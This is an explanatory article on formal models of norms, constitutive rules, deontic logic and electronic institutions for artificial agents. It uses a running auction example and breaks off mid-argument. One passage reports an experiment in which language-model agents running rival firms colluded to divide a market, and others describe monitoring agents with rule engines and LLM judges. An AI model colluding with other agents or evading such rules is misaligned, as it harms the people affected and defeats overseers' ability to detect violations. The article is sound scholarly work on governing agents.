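# Representing norms and violations in formal models for artificial agents

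## What norms, institutions and violations are

A formal model of norms describes rules of conduct precisely enough for a computer to work with. It sets out who has to do what, under which conditions, and what follows if they do not. The agents are usually programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, such as bidding in markets, booking flights or installing software on other machines. Computer scientists call a system a normative multi-agent system when it represents norms explicitly and contains several agents that can follow or break them. An agent can use the model to work out its duties, and the people who oversee the agents can use it to check whether anyone has broken a rule.

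Most of the vocabulary comes from philosophy and logic, and it is a good deal older than the software.

### Facts that exist because of rules

The philosopher John Searle's *Social Ontology* (2006) uses the example of a dog watching American football to separate two kinds of fact. The dog can see a man carry a ball across a line but cannot see him score a touchdown, because nothing in the physical scene amounts to a touchdown until people count it as one. The man's crossing of the line with the ball is a brute fact, which holds whatever the rules of any game may be, while his scoring is an institutional fact, which holds only because of the rules. Institutional facts like this are still not matters of opinion, and a fan who denies the score is wrong. A program that logs network messages likewise records only brute facts until somebody supplies a rule that gives the messages institutional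 status.

A constitutive rule, in Searle's terms, has the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, kicking a ball into the net counts as a goal in a football match. Without this rule, people could still kick balls into nets, but they could not score goals. A regulative norm governs something people could do without it, as speed limits govern driving. Constitutive rules can also stack, with the Y of one rule serving as the X of the next. Certain noises count as an English sentence, uttering that sentence counts as making a promise, and making that promise counts as entering a contract.

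Rules of this kind matter because the status they assign, the Y, has consequences. Searle gives the example of a community that builds a wall around its dwellings, which decays over the years until only a line of stones remains. If people go on treating the stones as a boundary that they are not supposed to cross, the stones still perform the wall's function, though anyone could step over them. They have a status function, which is a function that a thing or a person can perform only because people accept that it has a certain status. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle says that a status carries deontic powers, such as rights, duties, permissions and authority. A parking ticket, for example, brings a duty to pay the fine. Philosophers dispute whether acceptance alone can create duties, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* recounts, but a modeller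 can use the scheme without settling that. A designer can attach duties to a status ("winner", "seller") and let the constitutive rules determine who currently holds it.

### Obligation, prohibition and permission

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with duty and permission, and its basic vocabulary needs only one undefined operator. Write O p for "it is obligatory that p", where p is a statement such as "the borrowed car is back by noon", and ¬ for "not". The other two operators follow:

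- F p ("p is forbidden") means O ¬p.
- P p ("p is permissible") means ¬O ¬p.

Something is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory, and permissible if its opposite is not obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces these definitions, or close variants, back to the medieval philosopher William of Ockham. Current work on learning agents uses the same three letters for these concepts. For instance, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses them along with the same division of norms into constitutive and regulative.

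In this sense of permission, whatever is obligatory is also permissible, so a borrower who must return the car by noon also "may" return it by noon. In ordinary speech, "you may" suggests a free choice. The logic has a separate term for that, "optional", which applies to p when neither p nor ¬p is obligatory. Returning the car with more charge than it had would be optional. Given these definitions, every statement falls into exactly one of three classes (obligatory, forbidden or optional) if and only if nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. Standard deontic logic, the benchmark system, adopts this condition as an axiom. The axiom is open to doubt, because two managers can give the same worker conflicting orders.

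The obligation operator O alone also leaves out most of what an agent has to know. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) adopts a fuller list from the logician Georg Henrik von Wright. On this list, a complete prescription specifies who is to act, what they are to do, in what circumstances, and whether the act is obligatory, permitted or prohibited (the prescription's mood).

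They also warn against confusing permission with power, using the example of a priest whose church does not permit him to marry a couple of mixed religion unless the two promise to bring up their children in the faith. If he marries them without the promise, the marriage is still valid under the church's own rules, though he may face a reprimand. He had the power to marry them without having permission. In the terms used above, the constitutive rule applied to the same act that broke a regulative norm. A model that recorded only permitted acts as valid would wrongly represent the couple as unmarried.

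### Rules that agents can break

Logicians modelled obligation on necessity, but what is obligatory can be false, while what is necessary cannot. A car that is due back by one o'clock, for example, may still be out then. Physical constraints work like necessity, in that an agent behind a locked door does not leave the room. A norm can be broken and still be in force. It has to be in force for the breach to count as a violation, because if a rule lapsed whenever somebody ignored it, nobody could be held to account for breaking it.

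Andrighetto and colleagues illustrate the difference with train tickets. One railway lets anybody board and relies on inspectors, who catch some of the passengers without tickets. A metro operator installs barriers that open only for ticket holders. This seems to turn the norm into a physical fact, but a determined passenger can still break the barrier and ride free. They argue that there would be no point in speaking of a norm if violating it were impossible in every conceivable way.

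Their practical argument seems the stronger one. A designer who rules out illegal behaviour by specification cannot specify what should happen when it occurs anyway. Some norms cannot be enforced this way at all, because a gate can stop a forbidden act but cannot make an autonomous agent perform a required one, such as paying a bill. For required acts, the designer mostly has to rely on incentives and deterrents, and the agent may decide that the penalty is worth accepting. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) expects a norm-capable agent to identify the relevant norms, detect violations, and consider the consequences when choosing whether to comply.

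Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, hold that the importance of a norm becomes clear when people decide to violate it. Their example is a driver who breaks the speed limit to get his partner, who is in labour, to the hospital, and nobody blames him. One could reply that the speed limit has an unwritten exception for emergencies, in which case the driver does not violate it. On either reading, a car that could not exceed the limit would handle this case wrongly.

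### An auction in three layers

A small auction among software agents brings these pieces together. It has four rules, with days counted from the closing of the auction:

1. While the auction is open, a message to the auctioneer that names an amount counts as a bid of that amount by the sender.
2. The agent with the highest bid at closing counts as the winner.
3. The winner must pay 100 by day 3.
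4. A winner who has not paid by then must pay 110 by day 10.

The first two rules are constitutive and the last two are regulative. Rule 4 creates a contrary-to-duty obligation, which takes effect only when someone has violated another obligation.

A model of this auction has three layers. The bottom layer consists of events in the world (messages, transfers of money and the passing of time). The middle layer is the institutional state, the set of institutional facts that hold at a given moment, such as who has bid and who has won. The top layer is the normative state, the record of which norms are in force, fulfilled or violated, and by whom. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, take part.

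| Event in the world | Institutional state | Normative state |
|---|---|---|
| A sends "80" | Auction open; A has bid 80 | No duty to pay |
| B sends "100" | A has bid 80, B has bid 100 | No duty to pay |
| Closing time passes | Auction closed; B is the winner | B must pay 100 by day 3 |
| C sends "120" | No change | No change |
| Day 3 ends without a transfer from B | B is still the winner | B has violated the first duty; B must pay 110 by day 10 |
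| B transfers 110 on day 8 | B has paid 110 | B has fulfilled the second duty; the first stays on record as violated |

C's message is as real an event as the other two and names the largest sum, but it has no effect under the rules because the context that rule 1 requires no longer holds. Conversely, the normative state changes at the end of day 3 even though nobody does anything. The last row also needs a rule that is missing from the list, which is that a transfer to the seller's account counts as payment. Such rules are easy to leave out because human readers assume them without noticing.

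Each layer can go wrong in its own way. Suppose B writes "a hundred from me", but the software that reads incoming messages accepts only digits. The message arrives, but the software records no bid, and A wins with 80. Or suppose the software recognises both bids but, through a sorting error, declares A the winner. A then owes 100, a sum it never offered, and after day 3 the system will report A for a violation, although the payment rules have worked as written.

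The remaining error is a missed violation. Non-payment produces no message, so a monitor that runs only when a message arrives records no violation at the end of day 3, and the duty to pay 110 never comes into force. B can then pay 100 on day 8 and appear to have complied. A seller who sees only that the payment is wrong cannot tell these errors apart, but an overseer with a separate record for each layer can find the first entry that does not follow from the one below it.

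### Where the field came from, and why it is back

Scholars in the Islamic world were comparing duty with necessity by the tenth century, and Ernst Mally published a symbolic logic of obligation in 1926. Modern deontic logic dates from von Wright's 1951 essay "Deontic Logic", which *The Background of Constitutive Rules* (Lorini and Żełaniec, 2018) treats as the culmination of a revolution in the philosophy of norms.

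Researchers in artificial intelligence and law then tried to put legal rules into a form that programs could reason with. Andrighetto and colleagues list several requirements for this that a simple logic does not meet. A legal conclusion usually holds only presumptively, because another section of the statute may contain an exception. A rule that a legislature has abrogated still applies to earlier events. Each formal rule should match one identifiable piece of the legal text, since otherwise nobody can check or update the model.

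According to *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), research on norms in multi-agent systems began with the "social laws" that Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed in 1995, which are constraints a designer imposes on agents to prevent coordination failures. Later researchers turned norms into explicit objects that agents could reason about. They also built electronic institutions, software environments that fix the roles, admissible messages and sanctions but not how each agent works internally. Seminars at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in 2007, 2009 and 2012 worked on common definitions, with partial success. The volume from the 2012 seminar offers three definitions of a normative multi-agent system and lets designers put norms either into the agents themselves or only into the specification of the whole system.

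That choice has become pressing again with agents built on large language models, which take instructions in ordinary language. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes a move from rigid, logic-based rules to principles in natural language, often a sentence or two in the agent's standing instructions. Dignum and Dignum object that such agents have no explicit norms or roles against which anyone could verify their conduct. In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ghoroghi (2026) observes that recent work on these agents has begun to rebuild parts of the older theory while drawing only partly on it. He adds that researchers in fast-moving fields often rediscover ideas before reading the earlier work.

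The best argument for going back is an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which language models ran competing firms in a simulated market. Such firms tend to divide the market between them instead of competing. The experiment compared three regimes over 90 runs each. With no governance, severe collusion occurred in half the runs. A written ban on collusion in the models' instructions brought no reliable improvement. Under a public, machine-readable set of rules, with sanctions that a separate program applied on evidence from the market, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs. Because the third regime added explicit rules and sanctions together, the experiment does not show how much each contributed. It is good evidence that telling an agent about a norm is not enough, but much weaker evidence for any particular notation.

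*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) considers an agent that may install software on a company's machine only if it accepts a duty to notify the head of information security. Rego and Cedar, two languages for writing access policies, can express the permission to install but not the duty to notify someone afterwards, because they have no construct for obligations.

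In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents can report one another for breaking norms, and a report may lead to a ban. A language model also acts as judge. It receives the list of norms and an agent's recent actions, and returns 1 for a clear violation or 0 for none. This is quick to set up, but it combines the three layers in one step. The model must decide what the actions count as, whom the norm binds and whether the agent has broken it, and if the score is wrong, you can't tell from it which of these decisions was mistaken.

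Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, question whether the older field's concepts carry over to language models. They point out that its usual definition of how a norm emerges assumes that the experimenter designed the agents' mechanism for learning or spreading norms. Nobody designed such a mechanism into a language model. They would instead look for regularities in a group's behaviour that the members maintain by affecting what is at stake for one another, and that could have turned out differently in another group. Their objection applies to norms that emerge among agents unplanned. It doesn't apply to the auction, where somebody wrote the rules down and the open question is whether the agents follow them.

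## Recording that one thing counts as another

A program that runs the auction needs rule 1, under which a message that names an amount counts as a bid, in a form it can compute with. The material conditional A → B, the "if ... then" of elementary logic, is too weak on its own to express this rule. It is false only when A is true and B is false, so if C never sends a message, "C sent a message → C owns the auction house" is true, though nobody would want it as a rule of the auction. The material conditional also has no place for context, which matters because the same message sent after closing time is not a bid. Logicians have repaired it in several ways, and the repaired versions classify different messages as bids.

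### A conditional that belongs to an institution

Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot set the pattern in *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power* (1996). They introduced a new connective, A ⇒ₛ B, for "A counts as B in institution s". They paired it with an operator Dₛ, where Dₛ A means roughly that A holds as far as institution s is concerned. One principle connects the two:

- (A ⇒ₛ B) → Dₛ(A → B)

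If messages count as bids in the auction, then "if message, then bid" is one of the constraints under which the auction operates, written Dₛ(message → bid). The operator Dₛ obeys a standard logic called KD, so a program can combine this constraint with the fact Dₛ(message) to derive Dₛ(bid). Under KD, Dₛ A and Dₛ ¬A cannot both hold, which keeps each institution consistent. A raffle that receives the same message has no such constraint, so the message does not count as a bid there.

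Jones and Sergot accepted some familiar principles for the "counts as" connective. If a message counts as a bid and also counts as accepting the auction's terms, then it counts as both together. If a message and a raised hand each count as a bid, then "a message or a raised hand" counts as a bid.

In ordinary logic, whatever guarantees p also guarantees "p or q", for any q. Jones and Sergot rejected this rule for "counts as" statements. *Revisiting Constitutive Rules*, by Sileno, Boer and van Engers, cites their example. An official's words at a wedding count as a means of guaranteeing that the couple are married, but it would be bizarre to conclude that the words also count as a means of guaranteeing that either Nixon is impeached or the couple are married.

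The operator Dₛ still allows this kind of weakening. Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Defeasible Logic of Institutional Agency*, object that "somebody made a bid" should not yield the institutional fact "somebody made a bid or drank some water". They also find it strange that KD turns every logical truth into a fact of every institution. In the work they build on, Dₛ covers only the institutional facts of s, and its logic is weaker. Jones and Sergot meant Dₛ to cover all the constraints that apply in an institution, including logical and causal ones, so on their reading the extra conclusions are harmless. The narrow operator is better for a log that an overseer has to read, because the broad one would add endless useless entries for each real one.

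Jones and Sergot were less sure about transitivity, the principle that A counts as C whenever it counts as some B that itself counts as C. Searle's chain from noises to a sentence to a promise to a contract suggests that it holds. They were inclined to accept it because they had found no convincing counterexample, but they left the question open. Their caution was reasonable. Suppose an auction house has a rule that a message from a suspended agent counts as a bid, so that it appears in the public history, and another rule that a bid counts as a binding offer. With transitivity, the suspended agent's message counts as a binding offer. The house may well have wanted bids to be binding only when they come from agents in good standing, and a modeller who adopts transitivity has to write that restriction into the second rule.

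### Contexts as sets of possible worlds

Grossi, Meyer and Dignum (2008), in *The many faces of counts-as*, start from a simpler idea, which is that to say X counts as Y is to classify X as a Y. They model a context as a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is one complete way that things could be. The context of an institution contains the worlds in which all of its rules hold. Write [c]φ for "φ is true in every world in c". On the classificatory reading, "A counts as B in c" means:

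- [c](A → B)

This brings back the material conditional, but the conditional is no longer true just because C sent no message. "C sent a message → C owns the auction house" would have to hold in every world that fits the auction's rules, including worlds where C does send a message.

Their example is a regulation under which self-propelled conveyances count as vehicles. Cars are self-propelled conveyances whatever any regulation contains, so under this one cars count as vehicles. With [u] for "in every possible world", the inference looks like this:

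1. [c](conveyance → vehicle)
2. [u](car → conveyance)
3. [c](car → vehicle)

Line 3 follows because both conditionals are true in every world in c. A legislator enacted line 1, but line 2 depends on what "car" means and would be true without the regulation. Line 3 is a conclusion that nobody enacted. The classificatory reading does not distinguish between these cases. Whatever holds in every world also holds in every world in c, so on this reading cars even count as self-propelled conveyances "in c", although that does not depend on the regulation.

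On the constitutive reading, the conditional A → B must also belong to the set of rules that defines the context, and it must fail in some possible world, written ¬[u](A → B). An intermediate reading, proper classification, adds only the second condition.

| Statement | Classification | Proper classification | Constitutive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-propelled conveyances count as vehicles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
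| Cars count as self-propelled conveyances | Yes | No | No |
| Cars count as vehicles | Yes | Yes | No |

The reading a program needs depends on the questions people will ask it. A camera that detects vehicles in a park needs only the classification. A driver who contests the fine wants to know which rule makes her car a vehicle, and the answer is line 1. The difference also matters when the law changes. If the legislator repeals line 1, line 3 should no longer hold. But if a programmer has stored "cars count as vehicles" as a separate rule, that rule will remain after the repeal, and the program will keep fining drivers under a regulation that no longer covers them.

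### What follows from a classification

Anyone who adopts [c](A → B) also takes on everything that follows from it logically, and some of that is unwelcome.

Since A → A is true in every world, everything counts as itself in every context. In *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella and van der Torre reject this property, called reflexivity, although an earlier model of theirs had it. They argue that counts-as is supposed to place brute facts under legal categories, and that a brute fact cannot itself be a legal category. They instead use input/output logic, in which a rule is a pair of an input condition and an output conclusion, and the designer chooses the principles for deriving further pairs. For example, one principle chains (a, x) and (x, z) into (a, z). The pair (a, a) appears only if the designer adds an identity principle, which Boella and van der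 Torre leave out. The outputs are then only institutional facts, which keeps the auction's bottom and middle layers separate. Proper classification also avoids reflexivity, because it excludes implications that hold everywhere, as A → A does.

The classificatory conditional also allows reasoning backwards, because [c](A → B) is equivalent to [c](¬B → ¬A). In the traffic regulation, whatever is not a vehicle therefore counts as something other than a self-propelled conveyance, which is merely odd. In the auction, the same kind of inference can hide a fault. The software recorded no bid when bidder B wrote "a hundred from me", and a program that reasoned backwards from the missing bid would conclude that B had sent no message. An input/output rule allows inference only from messages to bids, so the message stays on the record and someone can find the mistake.

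The most damaging consequence in practice is strengthening of the antecedent. If [c](A → B) holds, then so does [c](A ∧ F → B), for any further condition F. Suppose every message that names an amount counts as a bid, and C forges a message under B's name with the amount "150". The forged message also counts as a bid, and B wins the auction at a price it never offered. Jones and Sergot's connective does not have this property. In Governatori and Rotolo's example, a bidder raising one hand normally counts as a bid, but not if he is scratching his head with it.

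The constitutive reading does not help much here. "A forged message counts as a bid" is not one of the enacted rules, so it is not constitutive of the auction. But it is still true as a classification, and a program that acts on classifications will send B the bill. The modeller has to deal with the exception directly. One way is to build it into the condition, so that only a message with a valid signature counts as a bid. This works if someone can list the exceptions in advance, and anyone can then tell from the rule what a bid is. The alternative is defeasible rules, which other rules can override. Boella and van der Torre keep strengthening in their basic logic and then use priorities among the rules to decide which conclusions survive.

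### Definitions and events

So far, counts-as has related two descriptions of the same situation. A car is a vehicle as long as it is a car. But a bid remains after the bidder lowers his hand, as Sileno and colleagues point out. The formula [c](hand raised → bid) does not imply that the bid persists. A program that recomputed the institutional state from the current scene would drop every bid as soon as the bidder lowered his hand.

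They therefore distinguish classification rules from event rules and draw both as Petri nets, diagrams that represent a process by moving tokens between places. In their version, each token stands for a fact that currently holds. A classification such as "bikes count as vehicles" is a logical link between two places. An event rule is a transition, which fires when its conditions are met. For example, if an auction is open and someone raises a hand, the transition puts a bid token in an institutional place, and the token stays there until another transition removes it.

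In *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, Herzig, Lorini and Troquard define counts-as entirely in terms of events. They divide atomic facts into physical and institutional ones and treat an action as an assignment, which sets a fact to true or false. Counts-as relates two assignments and a role. For example, making certain gestures at a wedding, in the role of priest, counts as setting "the couple are married" to true. Agents can set only physical facts directly. Institutional facts, including who holds which role, change only through counts-as, so a program can trace each one to a physical action.

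Causation is a separate relation, which links physical actions to one another. For example, Jack's shooting Joe causes Jack's killing Joe, and the killing may count as murder. The logic has a mixed form of transitivity, in which an action that causes something that counts as B also counts as B. If clicking a button causes a program to send a message, and the message counts as a bid, then clicking the button counts as bidding. This seems right for most software, but the modeller must decide where a causal chain begins, because an agent that accidentally triggers another agent's message may count as having placed a bid.

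The model also has a coherence condition. If an action performed in one role counts as making an institutional fact true, the same action cannot count as making that fact false in any role. For example, "stop" could not suspend bidding when the auctioneer says it and lift the suspension when the seller says it. The auction would need a different message for each.

Neither treatment suits everything in the auction. "The agent with the highest bid so far counts as the leading bidder" works well as a definition, because the program can recompute the leader whenever a new bid arrives. If the modeller writes it as an event rule, each new high bid has to remove the old leader as well as install the new one, and a modeller who forgets the removal ends up with two leaders. Sileno and colleagues make the general point that where a relation holds between lasting states, an event model needs extra machinery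 for revision and is less efficient. Bids, however, need the event treatment. If a bid were defined by the presence of a message on the server, deleting old messages to save space would cancel it.

Sileno and colleagues doubt that logical conditionals or causal links can fully capture how brute facts give rise to institutional ones. They suggest supervenience instead, meaning that the institutional state cannot change unless something in the brute world has changed too. An auditor can therefore treat an institutional change with no physical event behind it as a sign of a software fault. The passing of closing time has to count as a physical event, or this check will wrongly flag every winner. Sileno and colleagues leave open how supervenience can account for people's ability to change the rules.

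### Rules that change rules

Herzig and colleagues acknowledge that no action can change their counts-as relation, although real institutions change theirs through new laws and agreements. This restriction is difficult to lift because the rules also determine who may change them. If a government vote counts as a change in the law, and the law determines who is in the government, then one change can affect whether the next is valid.

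King, Dignum and Jonker, in *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?* (2016), give every rule an identifier and record at each moment whether it is active. A rule-modifying rule makes some event, such as a vote, count as activating or deactivating another rule from a stated time, which may lie in the past. Events move the institution from one state to the next, while a rule change produces a new version of the institution, which starts from the original initial state and replays the same events under the changed rules. Since the replay may affect which rule changes were valid, the procedure repeats until the history stops changing.

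They apply this to a simplified episode from British tax law. A resident of the United Kingdom belongs to a business partnership in Jersey. Under the original rule, she owes tax in the first month of the tax year. After a court challenge, the government retroactively limits the rule to partnerships within the United Kingdom, so under the new version she never owed anything. A further amendment brings partnerships in Jersey back under the tax but creates no past duty that the preceding version lacked. The government then restores the original rule from the beginning, so under this final version she owed the tax all along.

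The European Convention on Human Rights forbids making people criminals retroactively. When King and colleagues add this as a condition on valid rule changes, the last step, restoring the old rule, only half succeeds. It takes two changes, deactivating the current rule and reactivating the original. The deactivation succeeds because it imposes no past duty on anybody, but the reactivation fails because it would impose one. The institution is left with no rule for taxing partnerships. This follows from the rules as written, but no government would have wanted it. A modeller should link the two changes so that both happen or neither does.

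Retroactive changes can also undermine themselves. Suppose a parliament votes to remove, from the beginning of time, the rule that lets it remove rules. If the vote succeeded, the parliament would never have had the power to remove that rule. King and colleagues treat such changes as optional and look for a consistent history in which as many rule changes as possible take effect, with earlier ones taking precedence. No consistent history includes this change, so the vote has no effect and the parliament keeps its power. In another case, a parliament orders people to paint their fences white, somebody builds a fence, and a monarch retroactively cancels the order. The parliament then retroactively strips the monarch of the power to cancel rules. This voids the cancellation, so the owner has to paint the fence.

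Retaining the old versions is the most useful part of this design for a monitor. If the law exempted a taxpayer for a month and she paid nothing, she complied with the rules in force at the time, even if the latest version lists an unpaid duty for that month. A system that overwrote its rules would show only the unpaid duty. However, while the framework can omit any rule that allows retroactive changes, it cannot express an explicit ban on them, such as the one in the United States Constitution.

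### Choosing a representation

Few systems need all of this. Wiles (2026) uses a plain version in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, with separate lists of constitutive rules, obligations and permissions, and each entry written as an arrow. For example, signing a contract makes someone an employee, and an employee may enter the office, so the program replaces "signed contract" with "is employee" and then with "can access office".

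Without this separation, a rule that imposes a duty can also end up containing a classification. When Wiles asked GPT-4 in January 2024 to formalise "Every man is obliged to run", it produced code that classified anyone it was applied to as a man and then obliged him to run. GPT-4 is long out of date, but human programmers make the same mistake. The mistake does no harm until someone changes the definition of the category and has to edit every rule that mentions it.

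Boella and van der Torre had earlier argued for counts-as rules using the example of a society in which fencing a field makes it one's property. The society could forbid people to enter fenced fields, or it could let a fenced field count as property and forbid people to enter property. Both designs produce the same violations. If the society later wants to exempt fields beside the river, the purely regulative design needs a special permission to enter them. With the other design, the society can rule that such a field is not property, which also determines how every other norm about property applies to it. However, this design adds a layer of rules to maintain, so a status used in only one norm may not be worth introducing.

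Wiles adopts both identity and strengthening. Identity keeps the facts that led to a conclusion alongside it, which helps explain why a door opened. A modeller who shares Boella and van der Torre's objection can get the same benefit by storing the reasons in a separate field. Strengthening is riskier because the implementation has no priorities or exceptions, so a contract signed under a false name still opens the office.

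The arrows also do not track changes in status by themselves. If a dismissed employee's signing of the contract is still on file, the rule as written still lets him in. "Employee" therefore needs event rules, so that signing starts the status and dismissal ends it. "Adult" can stay a definition, because nobody stops being over 18.

In the auction, events should likewise establish the bids and winners, and a definition should establish the leading bidder. The condition for a bid should include a check on the sender's identity. An auctioneer who wants to amend the terms during a sale needs something like King and colleagues' versions. It is much simpler to give each auction its own copy of the rules when it opens and allow no changes until the winner has paid.

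## Saying what a status does and who makes it hold

The program that runs the auction can apply rule 2 correctly and record B as the winner, but if no other rule mentions winners, B owes nothing and can claim nothing as a result. A modeller therefore has to specify what the status changes for the agent that holds it, and what makes B the winner beyond an entry in a database.

### A status as a bundle of powers and duties

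Formal models usually give a status meaning by attaching rules to it. In *Artificial Institutions*, Fornara, Viganò and colleagues consider a specification flawed if it includes a role with neither rules nor authority to act. In *A Metamodel for Verifying Institutions*, Viganò defines a status function as a set of powers and obligations, though he allows the set to be empty. A power lets the holder perform an institutional action, such as opening the auction. An obligation has conditions for when it starts and when the holder has fulfilled or violated it. Viganò writes prohibitions as obligations and, as in deontic logic, treats whatever is not prohibited as permitted, so he doesn't need to list permissions separately.

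The auctioneer's bundle, adapted from Fornara and colleagues, has one power and one duty. The power is to open the auction, which only the auctioneer can do, and only if at least two agents have registered. The duty is to open it within a set period once the start time has arrived and two agents have registered. A convention specifies that the auctioneer opens the auction by sending a declaration to all participants. Because this convention and the power are separate entries, the auction house can appoint a new auctioneer without changing the message format.

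| Status | Powers | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Auctioneer | Open the auction once two agents have registered | Open it when the start time arrives |
| Registered bidder | Place bids while the auction is open | None |
| Winner | None | Pay 100 by day 3, or else 110 by day 10 |

The duties belong to the status, and the program looks up who holds it, so the same entry for "winner" works in every auction.

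Once the bundles are explicit, a program can check them for mistakes. Viganò built a model checker, a tool that explores every state a system can reach. It tests whether each institutional event can happen in at least one run, whether agents can break each obligation as well as keep it, and whether an agent can cancel its own obligation. Viganò calls an institution irrational if it gives agents a power but always forbids them to use it, such as an auction where agents can bid but every bid is a violation.

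He ran the checker on other researchers' published model of buying and selling and found two faults. A merchant who received a request for goods had to send them, but could cancel this duty by refusing. Another rule counted the customer's payment as the transfer of ownership, but only the merchant had the power to transfer ownership, so the rule could never take effect. Viganò proposed that a request should oblige the merchant only to answer, and that the change of ownership should be an event that nobody performs. The check took a quarter of a second, but the model was small, and the number of states grows very quickly with a model's size.

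### What a status is for

An agent that wants the item on sale will find only an obligation to pay in the winner's bundle of norms, and no reason to win. Cunha, Hübner and de Brito (2021), in *Coupling purposes with status-functions in artificial institutions*, argue that this gap is common because most models use a status only to attach norms and leave its function unstated. They propose recording the purpose of each status explicitly, in terms of the goals that agents may have.

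Cunha and colleagues give an example of four agents, written by different programmers, that have the same goal in different words. One has the goal "have a book", another "get a book", and the other two word it partly in French and Portuguese. In a bookshop, a transfer of money counts as paying. An agent whose plan says "remit" instead of "pay" cannot find the right action, and even an agent whose plan says "pay" has no information connecting payment with having a book. Cunha and colleagues add a document that links "pay" to these goals. An agent can then work backwards from its goal to the status "pay", and from there to the transfer of money that counts as paying. In a library, the same goal would lead it to sign a loan.

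In the auction, "winner" would have the purpose "own the item". An agent with that goal finds the status, then rule 2, which requires the highest bid, and then rule 1, from which it learns to send a message naming an amount.

The difficulty over names has mostly moved to the document, where somebody has to add each new agent's wording. That matters less for agents built on language models, which can recognise "get a book" and "have a book" as the same goal. A more serious weakness is that nothing makes a stated purpose true. Cunha and colleagues acknowledge that the purposes are written by a developer rather than agreed among the agents. None of the auction's four rules obliges the seller to hand over the item, so B could win, pay 100 and receive nothing, and the normative state would show no violation. The auction needs a fifth rule requiring the seller to deliver within, say, two days of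 payment. A modeller can find such omissions by asking whose duty or power secures each purpose.

The new duty belongs in the seller's bundle, although the winner, B, benefits from it. Viganò's bundles list what the holder can do and must do, so B's right to the item appears only as the seller's obligation. Fornara and colleagues represent duties as commitments with a debtor and a creditor, which could record that the seller owes delivery to B. But in their model's norms, the creditor is always the institution. If the seller fails to deliver, the log will show the breach but not whom it wronged.

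### Power, permission and ability

The word "can" may refer to practical ability, institutional power or permission, which Jones and Sergot separated in their work on institutionalised power. After closing time, C has the practical ability to send "120" to the auctioneer but lacks the institutional power to bid, because the message no longer counts as a bid. Whether C has permission to send the message depends on whether the house forbids late messages.

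Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Computational Framework for Institutional Agency*, express the gap between ability and power with two operators. Eᵢ A means that agent i brings it about that A, and Hᵢ A means that i attempts to do so. Two principles govern them:

- Eᵢ A → A
- Eᵢ A → Hᵢ A

Hᵢ A does not imply A. For example, an agent that raises a hand at an auction has attempted to bid, but the attempt counts as a bid only if a constitutive rule of the auction makes it one.

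The priest who married a couple against his church's rules had the power to marry them but not the permission. Fornara and colleagues give a similar case, in which a car owner promises a spouse not to sell the car and then sells it. The sale is valid, but it violates the commitment. If the owner had lacked the power to sell, the same act would have had no institutional effect.

If sellers bid on their own items to drive up the price, the auction house can withhold the power to bid, so that a seller's message never counts as a bid. It can also leave the power in place and forbid its use, in which case the bid stands, B may end up paying more, and the log records a violation. Withholding the power protects B better, provided that the program can recognise the seller when the message arrives. If the seller bids through an accomplice, the house may learn of it only weeks later. By then the bid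 has counted, and the house can call it a breach only if a rule prohibited it.

In *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*, Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich see the same pattern in digital markets, where software approves transactions in advance but most fraudulent schemes are discovered afterwards. They observe that computer systems generally treat permission and power as the same thing, as when a database administrator grants a user a "privilege". Their counterexample is canon law, under which a man who leaves the priesthood keeps his sacramental powers but may no longer use them. A model with a single "priest" status would get this wrong, because removing the status would also remove the powers. A correct model needs one status for having been ordained, which carries the powers, and another for being in office, which carries the permission to use them.

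Models that distinguish power from permission can still define permission differently. Suppose no rule forbids a bystander to declare an auction closed. Under Viganò's definition, the bystander is permitted to close it, even though the declaration would have no effect. Fornara and colleagues count an institutional action as permitted only if the agent also has the power to perform it. Their definition gives an overseer a more useful list of what each agent may do because it leaves out acts that would have no effect.

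A counts-as rule does not always confer a power. *Legal Power* gives the example of theft, which presupposes the institution of ownership, although nobody has the legal power to steal. In the auction, B's failure to pay by the end of day 3 counts as default, so a program that treated every counts-as rule as conferring a power would wrongly list defaulting among B's powers.

### Acceptance or equilibrium

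All this specifies what a winner can and must do, but the program still assumes that B is the winner. For Searle, a status exists because a community collectively accepts it. Its deontic powers give people reasons for action that do not depend on what they want. For example, someone who has made a promise has a reason to keep it even if doing so has become inconvenient.

Ludwig (2020), in *The Social Construction of Legal Norms*, describes acceptance as matching intentions about a shared activity. For example, two people on a train can play chess with bottle caps on a checked tablecloth, provided that they both intend to use the same cap as the white queen. In a lasting institution, the intentions are conditional, so people are ready to go along whenever the occasion arises. An official's power over others lies entirely in this readiness, but it is still real. One person who stops going along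 can do very little to change a large institution, because so many others would have to stop too. People can also hold a status without accepting it, as prisoners of war do.

*Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala, 2014) starts from incentives and defines institutions as rules in equilibrium. A set of rules is in equilibrium if nobody can do better by departing from them while everyone else follows them. For example, the official speed limit on many American roads is 65 miles per hour, but cars travel at up to 75 because the police tolerate it, so the effective limit is about 75.

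Their model of property is a game in which two people each decide whether to use a piece of land. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the first person.

| | Second person uses it | Second person leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| First person uses it | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| First person leaves it | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both use the land, they fight and get nothing. If both leave it, either would gain by moving in. Under the rule that whoever arrived first uses the land and the other leaves it, each knows what to do, and neither can gain by breaking the rule alone. If each arrives first half the time, both average 1.5.

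Hindriks and Guala then argue that constitutive rules add nothing to such an institution except names. They begin with a regulative rule and split it in two:

1. Whoever first occupies a piece of land has the right to its exclusive use.
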